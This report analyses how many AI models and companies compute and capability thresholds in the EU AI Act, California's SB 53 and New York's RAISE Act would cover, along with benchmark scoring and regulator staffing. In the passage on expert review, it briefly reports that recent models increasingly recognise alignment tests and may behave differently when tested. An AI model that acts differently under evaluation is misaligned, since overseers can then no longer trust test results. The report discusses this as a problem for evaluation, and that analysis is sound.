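In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them met its criteria for notable models, and only 84 of those also had a specific compute estimate. Epoch's forecasts extrapolate from those 84, so at this threshold they would be too low by a factor of almost four even if every trend continued as expected. The undercount is small at 10^26 FLOP, because a model that large nearly always attracts attention. Forecasting the lower tier is therefore hard for the same reason as forecasting the reach of REACH and the GDPR, where forecasters knew the big companies and had to guess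 about the rest.

Exceeding the lower threshold takes modest resources. The larger model in *Thomson*, at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, took about 88,000 chip-hours to train, or less than four days on a thousand chips. The same chips would need about 80 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A company that trains a model as large as *Thomson*'s for a specialised product may never submit it to the public tests and leaderboards that Epoch searches, and, like some small importers of chemicals, it may not realise that the law applies to it.

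## From models to regulated companies

The duties in AI laws fall on companies, not models. A developer with eight large models still files as one company, so a forecast of model numbers needs several conversions before it can serve as a scope estimate for companies. In outline:

covered companies = (developers with a model above the threshold × share that offer it in the jurisdiction × share that pass any company test) + companies that acquire duties through someone else's model

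### Thirty-three models, twelve developers

The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu and Inflection | 2 each |
| ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and Saudi Aramco | 1 each |

The 33 models come from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each, but the top three developers account for 19 of them. The average will probably change. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models at the end of 2028 would mean 60 developers at the current average, but only 30 if the average doubled. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train models at the largest scale, as xAI and Mistral have done, which would raise the number of companies. But the big laboratories also keep releasing models, which adds to the number of models without adding companies.

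Small errors in the compute estimates can change the number of companies by a larger percentage than the number of models. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco are on the list only because of models that Epoch estimates at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the true figures were slightly lower, the list would lose four models (12%) and three companies (25%). OpenAI has more than one model on the list, so an error in a single estimate could not remove it.

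The 22 models that Epoch could not rule out also affect the company count unevenly. For example, the video generator Seedance would add no company, because it belongs to ByteDance, which is already on the list. Another video generator, Kling, would add a thirteenth company, Kuaishou.

### What counts as one model

Epoch counts a model and its later versions as one, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a similar approach. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts any later development by the same developer as part of the same model. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

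Epoch's list may therefore contain more models than the Commission would count. It lists GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the Commission would count the three as one, and the list would shrink to 31 models from the same 12 developers.

Versions do affect how many reports a developer must file. California's law, described below, requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer that substantially modifies a model twice would have to file three reports for one pre-training run.

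Joint projects can reduce the number of regulated companies. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the only provider, its term for the company that must meet the duties.

### The one-third rule

Companies often train a finished model further for their own purposes. The Commission decided that such a company should become a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the company uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

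For the largest models, this is a lot of compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would need about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. That would mean training the model on roughly 5 trillion more tokens. A company that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens would use about one five-thousandth of the necessary compute.

The Commission did not say how many companies it expected the rule to cover. It wrote that "currently few modifications" might meet the test and called the rule "primarily forward-looking", because companies may spend more on modifying models in future.

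The rule looks too narrow if its purpose is to catch dangerous changes. Removing a model's safety training can take very little compute and still change the risk the model poses. Kumar and Manning also point to companies that build software around a model, which may not need to train it further. The Commission can answer that the compute test is only indicative and that the real test is whether a change is significant, but forecasters would then have to predict the Commission's judgement as well as companies' spending.

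At the lower end, the rule may be too broad. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute must use a fixed threshold instead. For ordinary general-purpose models, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP. A hundred of the chips used for the larger *Thomson* model could perform that much computation in under three days. A legal publisher that trains an open model on its archive might use that much compute. It would have to document only its own changes and data, but it would still count as a regulated company.

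The fixed figure for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If nobody could estimate the compute of a model as large as Grok-3, a company modifying it would become a provider after using about 1/46 of the compute otherwise required. This may be rare, because companies usually modify secretive developers' models through the developer's own service. The Commission suggests that whoever controls the model's weights may count as the modifier in such cases.

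Under the rule, a developer can also take a model from below the threshold to above it, because the guidelines count the compute used to train any existing weights that the developer builds on. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company that trained it for another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a third of the original compute, would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^25. It would then apparently be the provider of a model with systemic risk, although it had done only about a quarter of the training itself.

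The one-third rule probably adds very few companies at the upper tier for now, since anyone who can afford such a large modification could nearly afford to train a frontier model. Nobody has published a comparable count for the lower tier, which has far more models to modify and where modifying one costs much less.

### Where developers offer their models

A developer comes under the AI Act if it places a model on the EU market, whether through a download, a cloud service or a chatbot, even if it has no office in the EU. The Commission also includes models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

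Developers can avoid being covered by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution and use. But if another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. If five companies did this, the rule could cover five companies instead of one. They would probably also know less than the developer about how the model was trained.

In the guidelines, the Commission also addressed two doubts Kumar and Manning had raised about the AI Act's scope. The Act covers text-to-video models unless they can do only a narrow set of tasks, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

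### Adding a test of company size

Some American states use a second test to spare small developers. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). They must publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Most of the other duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

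The committee had added a revenue test of $100 million in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. *More on SB 53*, a post on the newsletter Out of Control, points out that the test counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A retailer with a small AI laboratory could meet the threshold, while a startup with billions from investors but few customers would not. But the retailer would first have to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, which hardly any company outside the AI industry is likely to do.

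The best available scope estimate for SB 53 came from the advocates' side of the debate, not a state agency. *SB 53 FAQs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when the revenue limit was still $100 million, named only OpenAI and xAI as known to meet both conditions. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* described the law as reaching "the OpenAIs, Anthropics, and Googles" of the industry, which indicates the kind of company lawmakers had in mind but not how many.

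California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Only the legislature can now do this, which should make the definitions more stable and forecasts based on them slightly more reliable.

As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it exempted universities doing academic research, according to an analysis on JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The Governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley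 Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it can cover a developer based elsewhere if New Yorkers use its model.

New York will probably produce the first official count of companies above 10^26 FLOP, because its AI safety law requires large frontier developers to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and that neither the law nor the announcement names any covered company. A week later the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Frontier developers with less revenue have some duties under the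 law but don't have to register, so the register will leave them out. It will still be the closest thing to a test of BIS's abandoned forecast of "between zero and 15" companies, although BIS would have included owners of large computing clusters and had no revenue threshold.

### South Korea's estimate of zero

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes a safety duty only on AI systems that meet all three of its conditions. The system must have been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*).

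In September 2025 the South Korean government believed that no Korean or foreign model met the compute threshold, but it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In January 2026 it still believed that no existing model met the law's technical thresholds, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

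The September statement was almost certainly wrong about the compute condition. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released seven months earlier, used 4.6 times the threshold, and it rates that estimate as high-precision. The government could still have been right that nobody had a duty, because the other two conditions depend on judgement. The accuracy of a forecast of zero also can't be expressed as a ratio of actual to predicted companies, because that would mean dividing by zero. If one company turned out to be covered, the error could only be given as a difference of one.

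IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the 10^26 threshold ensures "very few models will ever meet the criteria". Threshold drift makes that unlikely if compute is the only criterion. The condition about the most advanced technology is a better reason to expect a short list, because a model that meets it this year may no longer meet it in two years.

The Korean law also requires foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative if their yearly sales exceed 1 trillion won or their sales of AI services exceed 10 billion won. Asia Business Daily gave OpenAI and Google as examples, so this duty already applied to at least two foreign developers, while in the government's view the safety duty applied to none.

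### Ways to stay outside

Two companies could avoid California's definition of a frontier developer by dividing a training run between them. The definition covers someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company continues with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. The affiliates clause wouldn't change this, because it combines revenue and not compute. A court might disregard the arrangement if the companies had planned it together.

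The same wording excludes from California's count a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model. Wharton notes that a model's compute total includes fine-tuning and later modifications, but such a company has not itself used 10^26 operations. Splitting a training run between two companies would not keep the second one out of the EU's count, because it would have used far more than a third of the original compute, and its total would include the first company's share.

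Distillation is harder to deal with because a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which can be far more capable than expected from its own training compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including any data the developer throws away.

In a hypothetical example, a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A student model with 70 billion parameters then trains on 5 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer instead has the teacher generate ten trillion tokens and keeps only the best tenth, the total rises to 1.01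 × 10^25 FLOP and the student model is covered. If the developer published all of the generated data, the compute used to generate it would not count toward the total.

New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The final version apparently drops this provision. It follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and JD Supra found no explicit coverage of distilled models in California's law.

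Distillation can take a model out of a rule's scope without taking out the company that made it. A laboratory that trains a teacher model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer in California even if it releases only the student model. A company that distills a competitor's model can stay outside the rule entirely, because it has no teacher of its own.

Fine-tuning after the main training run counts toward the EU threshold, so a model that was below it at release can cross it later, and the Commission expects developers to keep monitoring their totals. Compute spent on producing answers doesn't count, even when the model reasons at length. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.04 × 10^25.

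None of these methods is likely to keep the biggest developers off the list. To stay off the mid-2025 list, OpenAI would have had to keep eight models below the threshold, and Aramco only one. Avoidance, like errors in the estimates, mostly affects whether companies with one or two models near the threshold are counted.

### From Epoch's list to two company counts

The table converts the mid-2025 list into the companies regulated under the EU's rules for models with systemic risk and California's rules for large frontier developers. It assumes that the three Chinese developers and Aramco don't offer these models in the EU, that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, and that no modifier reached the one-third level.

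| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 33 | 2 |
| Models after merging versions | 31 | 2 |
| Developers of those models | 12 | 2 |
| Developers that offer them there | 8 | 2 |
| Developers that pass the revenue test | no test | 2 |
| Companies added by the one-third rule | 0 | no such rule |
| Covered companies | 8 | 2 |

The largest reduction in the EU column comes from counting developers instead of models, and the next largest comes from the territorial limit. If all four foreign developers offered their models in the EU, the EU count would be 12. In California, the higher threshold accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The revenue test removes no companies, since xAI and Anthropic almost certainly both had more than $500 million in revenue in 2025, counting xAI's affiliates.

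California's total of two companies is uncertain. Epoch's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could be too high, which would leave only xAI. Another eight models have no numerical estimate. If all eight were above 10^26, the number of models would rise from two to ten, but the number of companies would rise only to four, because all eight come from OpenAI and Google.

*SB 53 FAQs* also named two companies, OpenAI and xAI, whereas Epoch's estimates point to xAI and Anthropic.

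Both columns describe mid-2025, and developers have released many larger models since. In the EU, the listed companies also have until August 2027 to bring models they had already placed on the market into compliance. Anyone counting the companies with current duties therefore has to start from newer models, though many of the companies may be the same.

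## Capability triggers: scope that depends on tests and judgement

A company that distils a competitor's model can stay below every compute threshold and still have a very capable model. Lawmakers can cover such a company with a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do. But it is then harder to forecast how many models the rule will cover, because somebody has to test each model and decide what the results mean.

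### Definitions in law and in company policy

The EU AI Act uses training compute as a legal proxy for capability. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Training above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

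Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output. The others are benchmark results, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users, so a model can qualify partly because it is popular. The annex gives no weights or passing score, so a forecaster could know all seven facts about a model and still not know what the Commission would decide.

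The Commission can also update the criteria. A company whose model it has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

The revoked American order of 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. To apply the second part, a developer would have had to know what other people could make its model do with a little fine-tuning. In practice the reporting duty relied on compute thresholds, so BIS's forecast of zero to 15 companies is not an estimate of how many models met the capability definition.

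AI developers also set capability levels in their own safety frameworks, which California now requires large developers to publish. When a model reaches a level, the developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's comparable level covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. The two definitions sound similar, but each company chooses its own tests and decides whether its models have reached the level.

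### No register of abilities

The SEC at least had an industry code for every company, but no official register records what AI models can do. Forecasters also can't work out a model's capabilities from its size the way Epoch estimates training compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is the closest thing to a common scale. Epoch AI publishes the scores of record-setting models, most with an uncertainty range. A law could, for example, have covered every model scoring at least 155.

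| Model | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.05 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to above 161 |

A regulator using the central score would have counted three of these models by March 2026, the first in December. A regulator that required the whole range to be above 155 would have counted only GPT-5.4 Pro. If developers had to report any model that might be above 155, all four would have counted, the first in November.

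Other developers can then follow quickly. If they improve as fast as the leader, the delay is:

months behind = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, cites Epoch's estimate that the leader gains 16.6 points a year. At that rate, a developer five points behind would cross the capability threshold less than four months after the leader, and one ten points behind would cross it after about seven. If ten developers were within ten points of the leader, the number above the threshold could go from one to 11 in about seven months. A forecaster who was wrong about the first crossing by only half a year could then predict several times too many or too few developers for that year.

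The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. Anyone who had extended the older trend in those three measures would have expected models to cross capability thresholds later than they did.

### Crossings that developers have declared

Three leading developers made their first announcements about biological capability thresholds within about ten weeks of each other, according to their release documents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the safeguards for its higher safety level. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology on 17 July. Google reported on 1 August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is set below the capability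 level itself.

None of the developers had shown that its model was dangerous. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and OpenAI described its decision as precautionary. These declarations resemble the precautionary filings under REACH and the GDPR, except that each developer was applying its own rule. There would probably be more such declarations than models that experts could prove had crossed a threshold.

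The cyber dates are further apart. Google reported in spring 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. An early warning and a full crossing are different events, so the gap of about ten months doesn't mean OpenAI's models were ten months behind. Measuring how fast developers follow one another would require running all their models through the same tests.

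### One benchmark, five counts

Even with identical tests, the count can depend mostly on how the testers combine the answers. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. They used the answers to calculate how often a model would succeed at least once in several tries and how often it would succeed every time.

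If a law covered every model that scored at least 90%, the number covered would be:

| What counts as success | Models covered, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries at a family (four per question) | 18 |
| At least one right answer in four tries at a question | 14 |
| A right answer on a single try | 12 |
| Four right answers in four tries at a question | 9 |
| Sixteen right answers in 16 tries at a family | 1 |

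The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% under the strictest rule. Only GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded 90% under that rule, scoring 92.4%. Its margin of error was 4.3 points, so its true score might be below 90%.

GPT-6.2 Sol was right 97.3% of the time on a single try, and it answered all 16 tries correctly for 86.9% of question families. If its errors had been random, the second figure would have been about 65% (0.973^16). If it had always failed the same few questions, scattered across families, and never missed the others, the figure would have been about 90% (0.973^4). The actual result is much closer to 90%, so its errors were mostly concentrated on particular questions. A forecaster who knew only the single-try score could not have worked out the 86.9% figure.

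Scores also depend on the reasoning effort setting, and those above are for high effort. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 to 20 points under the strictest rule, which would have left no model above 90%. The older GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points and would have scored higher than its successor.

Testers also have to choose how to score refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strictest score by 4.4 points. That is reasonable for harmless questions about coffee mugs. In a test of weapons knowledge, a refusal shows that the safeguards worked, and the model may still have the knowledge.

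No law uses this benchmark, and it consists of questions that at least one model had got wrong, so a test of dangerous skills might produce a smaller spread. The right scoring rule also depends on the danger. An attacker looking for a software flaw can discard 15 failures and use the one success, but a hospital that lets a model calculate doses needs it to be right every time. Article 51 mentions benchmarks but doesn't specify which scoring rule to use.

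Experts can also disagree with an automatic score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had software maintainers review AI-written code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. METR's *Notes* report that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A trigger for "can do a software engineer's work" would cover fewer models if maintainers graded the work. METR's researchers also found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because a setting looks fake. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, better scoring won't correct the result.

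### Whether compute still tracks capability

Regulators could avoid these problems if training compute remained a good stand-in for capability. In November 2026, OpenAI published data that allow a partial check of this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further improvement takes a larger increase in compute, which would suggest a slowdown. Either OpenAI suddenly used much more compute or it got much more out of each operation, and a chart of loss against release date can't show which.

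The forum user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that both had happened. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research and spare computing power within months. If so, the link between compute and loss may still hold, and the jump shows only that progress can come in bursts.

The jump may also matter less for capability than it seems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two capability indexes had stayed on trend when the loss had not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A law with a threshold based on either index would not have suddenly covered many more models.

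The years before the jump are stronger evidence against relying on pretraining alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The EU's compute total includes this stage, so the comparison weakens the case for a loss threshold more than the case for a compute threshold.

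Ivanov measured the same effect in 19 models with public weights. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half their progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models.

The same amount of compute also trains a better model each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019, which is an improvement by a factor of about 1.9 each year. This rate is near the bottom of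 the range that Epoch cites, and it comes from tiny models and easy tests.

Compute probably still separates large models from small ones of the same generation. But regulators can't assume that a given amount of compute will yield steadily more capability over time. The Act's recitals call for thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP can meet that standard when lawmakers choose it but stop meeting it later.

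### The Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%

The closest thing to a test of an official AI forecast concerns a different part of the AI Act. In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be "high-risk", the category with most of the Act's duties for ordinary AI products. This trigger depends on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, rather than its capability, but somebody still has to judge whether each system meets it.

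appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, classified 106 systems under the draft law. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports 19 high-risk systems, 44 low-risk ones, one that might be prohibited and 42 that the reviewers could not classify.

| Treatment of the 42 unclear systems | High-risk share | Relative to the Commission's 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All low-risk | 18% | 1.2 |
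| Left out of the total | 30% | 2.0 |
| All high-risk | 58% | 3.8 |

These ratios show that the Commission's estimate could be nearly right or far too low, depending on 42 judgements. They are not true accuracy ratios, because the law was still a draft and nobody had filed anything. In discussions with appliedAI, EU institutions thought that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk category as a precaution, just as many organisations had appointed data protection officers under the GDPR to be safe.

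Most of the doubtful cases arose from undefined words. The draft covered AI that allocates tasks to workers, but it was unclear whether a route suggestion to a truck driver was a "task" if the driver could ignore it. It also covered AI used on behalf of law enforcement, which might or might not include a bank's legally required checks for money laundering. Reviewers had similar trouble with "safety component". An app that predicts when a lift needs maintenance is not part of the lift, but people could get hurt if it fails.

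The sample can't show whether the Commission was right. appliedAI used public examples from general business functions only, so it left out medicine, education and public administration. Human resources accounted for nine of the 19 high-risk systems but only ten of the systems in the sample. Without it, 10 of 96 systems would have been high-risk, or about 10%, which is in the middle of the Commission's range. Some systems were unclear only because their descriptions were too short. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* adds that the data are skewed towards Germany and industry, and that the analysis did not apply a filter in Article 6(3) of the final law, which exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk.

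A larger study avoids some of these problems but counts companies instead of systems. In appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, reviewers could not classify 69 of 628 German AI startups. They judged 142 of the other 559, or 25%, to be high-risk. The share of all 628 is between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the 69 are high-risk. Both ends are above the Commission's range, but the Commission forecast a share of systems, and AI startups may concentrate on hiring, health and other sensitive uses.

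The proportion of unclear cases was 11% instead of 40%. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification, meant to help with such cases, were due on 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

### Following the risk or knowing in advance

The argument for capability triggers is that they track the danger that worries lawmakers. They cover a distilled model that can help a novice make a pathogen, however little compute it took to train, and leave out a large but mediocre model. The legislature also does not have to keep adjusting a FLOP threshold as training methods improve. The number of covered models will still grow as more developers reach the capability level, but each addition will be a model that lawmakers meant to cover.

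A developer cannot be sure whether a capability trigger covers it until it has trained and tested the model, and by then it has spent the money. With a compute threshold, it can calculate this before training starts. But developers can also predict capability to some extent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, this is a forecast of general strength, not of skill at a particular dangerous task, and it describes the model before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

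Uncertainty about scope can harm even companies that turn out not to be covered. Long before the AI Act applied, AI vendors told appliedAI that customers were very reluctant to use a system that might be high-risk.

Capability triggers also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, because a weak test can keep a model below the threshold. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a related problem with Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss score and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training data and code, and possibly train the model further to bring out abilities its developer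 has hidden. Auditors would have needed to do much the same work to apply the American phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit".

Such audits may become more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The uncertainty probably matters little to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which already test for dangerous capabilities and can expect almost any such rule to cover them. It matters more to a smaller developer whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP but does unusually well on benchmarks. That developer might first learn that its model has systemic risk when the Commission designates it.

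## Designing AI rules that can tolerate a wrong count

Forecasts of how many AI models a rule will cover can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Lawmakers can design the rule so that such an error does little harm. The harm is easiest to see in the regulator's staffing, because the EU has revealed roughly how many people oversee the most capable models.

### Thirty-six people and an unknown number of models

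The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

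No one seems to have published a figure for how much work each model takes. The table applies an assumed half a person-year per model per year, or six people for a month, to Kumar and Manning's forecasts. Low and high are the ends of their 90% intervals.

| Models the office oversees | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2026 | 51 models, 26 staff | 77 models, 39 staff | 119 models, 60 staff |
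| All above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2028 | 103 models, 52 staff | 165 models, 83 staff | 306 models, 153 staff |
| All above 10^26 FLOP, end of 2028 | 45 models, 23 staff | 81 models, 41 staff | 148 models, 74 staff |
| One year's releases within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 6 models, 3 staff | 15 models, 8 staff | 35 models, 18 staff |

With 36 people, the office would have ten more than it needs at the low count for 2026 and 24 too few at the high count. The EU would probably need fewer staff than these counts imply, because the forecasts are worldwide and an old model that few people use needs little attention. But if each model took a full person-year, the number of staff needed would double, so a regulator needs to estimate the work per model as carefully as the number of models.

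The EU AI Office can't quickly correct a staff shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office has since found an adviser, and that its safety and compliance units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more positions in 2027.

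Some of those positions may go to other work. Recent amendments to the AI Act also make the office supervise AI systems whose developer built the underlying model. The Commission estimates that this takes 53 full-time posts, according to a Council of the EU document, and that it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. The remaining 38 are close to the 40 expected in 2027. If they are largely the same posts, the number of people evaluating models would hardly grow. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. That would be just enough for the table's high count at the end of 2028.

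### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A frontier-relative threshold is a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far. If the fraction is a tenth and the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule covers new models above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That is close to the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds should pick out.

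The fixed 10^25 threshold would add a median of 48 models in 2028, so the frontier-relative threshold, at 14 to 16, would cover about a third as many new models that year. The 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 by the end of 2028 are a running total, so they aren't comparable with either annual figure.

The stability follows largely from how Kumar and Manning built their forecast. They assume that models within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90% of each year's training compute. If the largest model uses a share *s* of the total, and the average model in that group is a fraction *a* of its size, then:

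models in the group ≈ 0.9 ÷ (*a* × *s*)

The formula no longer includes total compute, so a forecaster who is badly wrong about how fast compute will grow can still get this count right. But the count depends on the share *s*. Cutting *s* from 20% to 5% raises the count fourfold, which is why the forecast's 90% interval still runs from 6 to 35.

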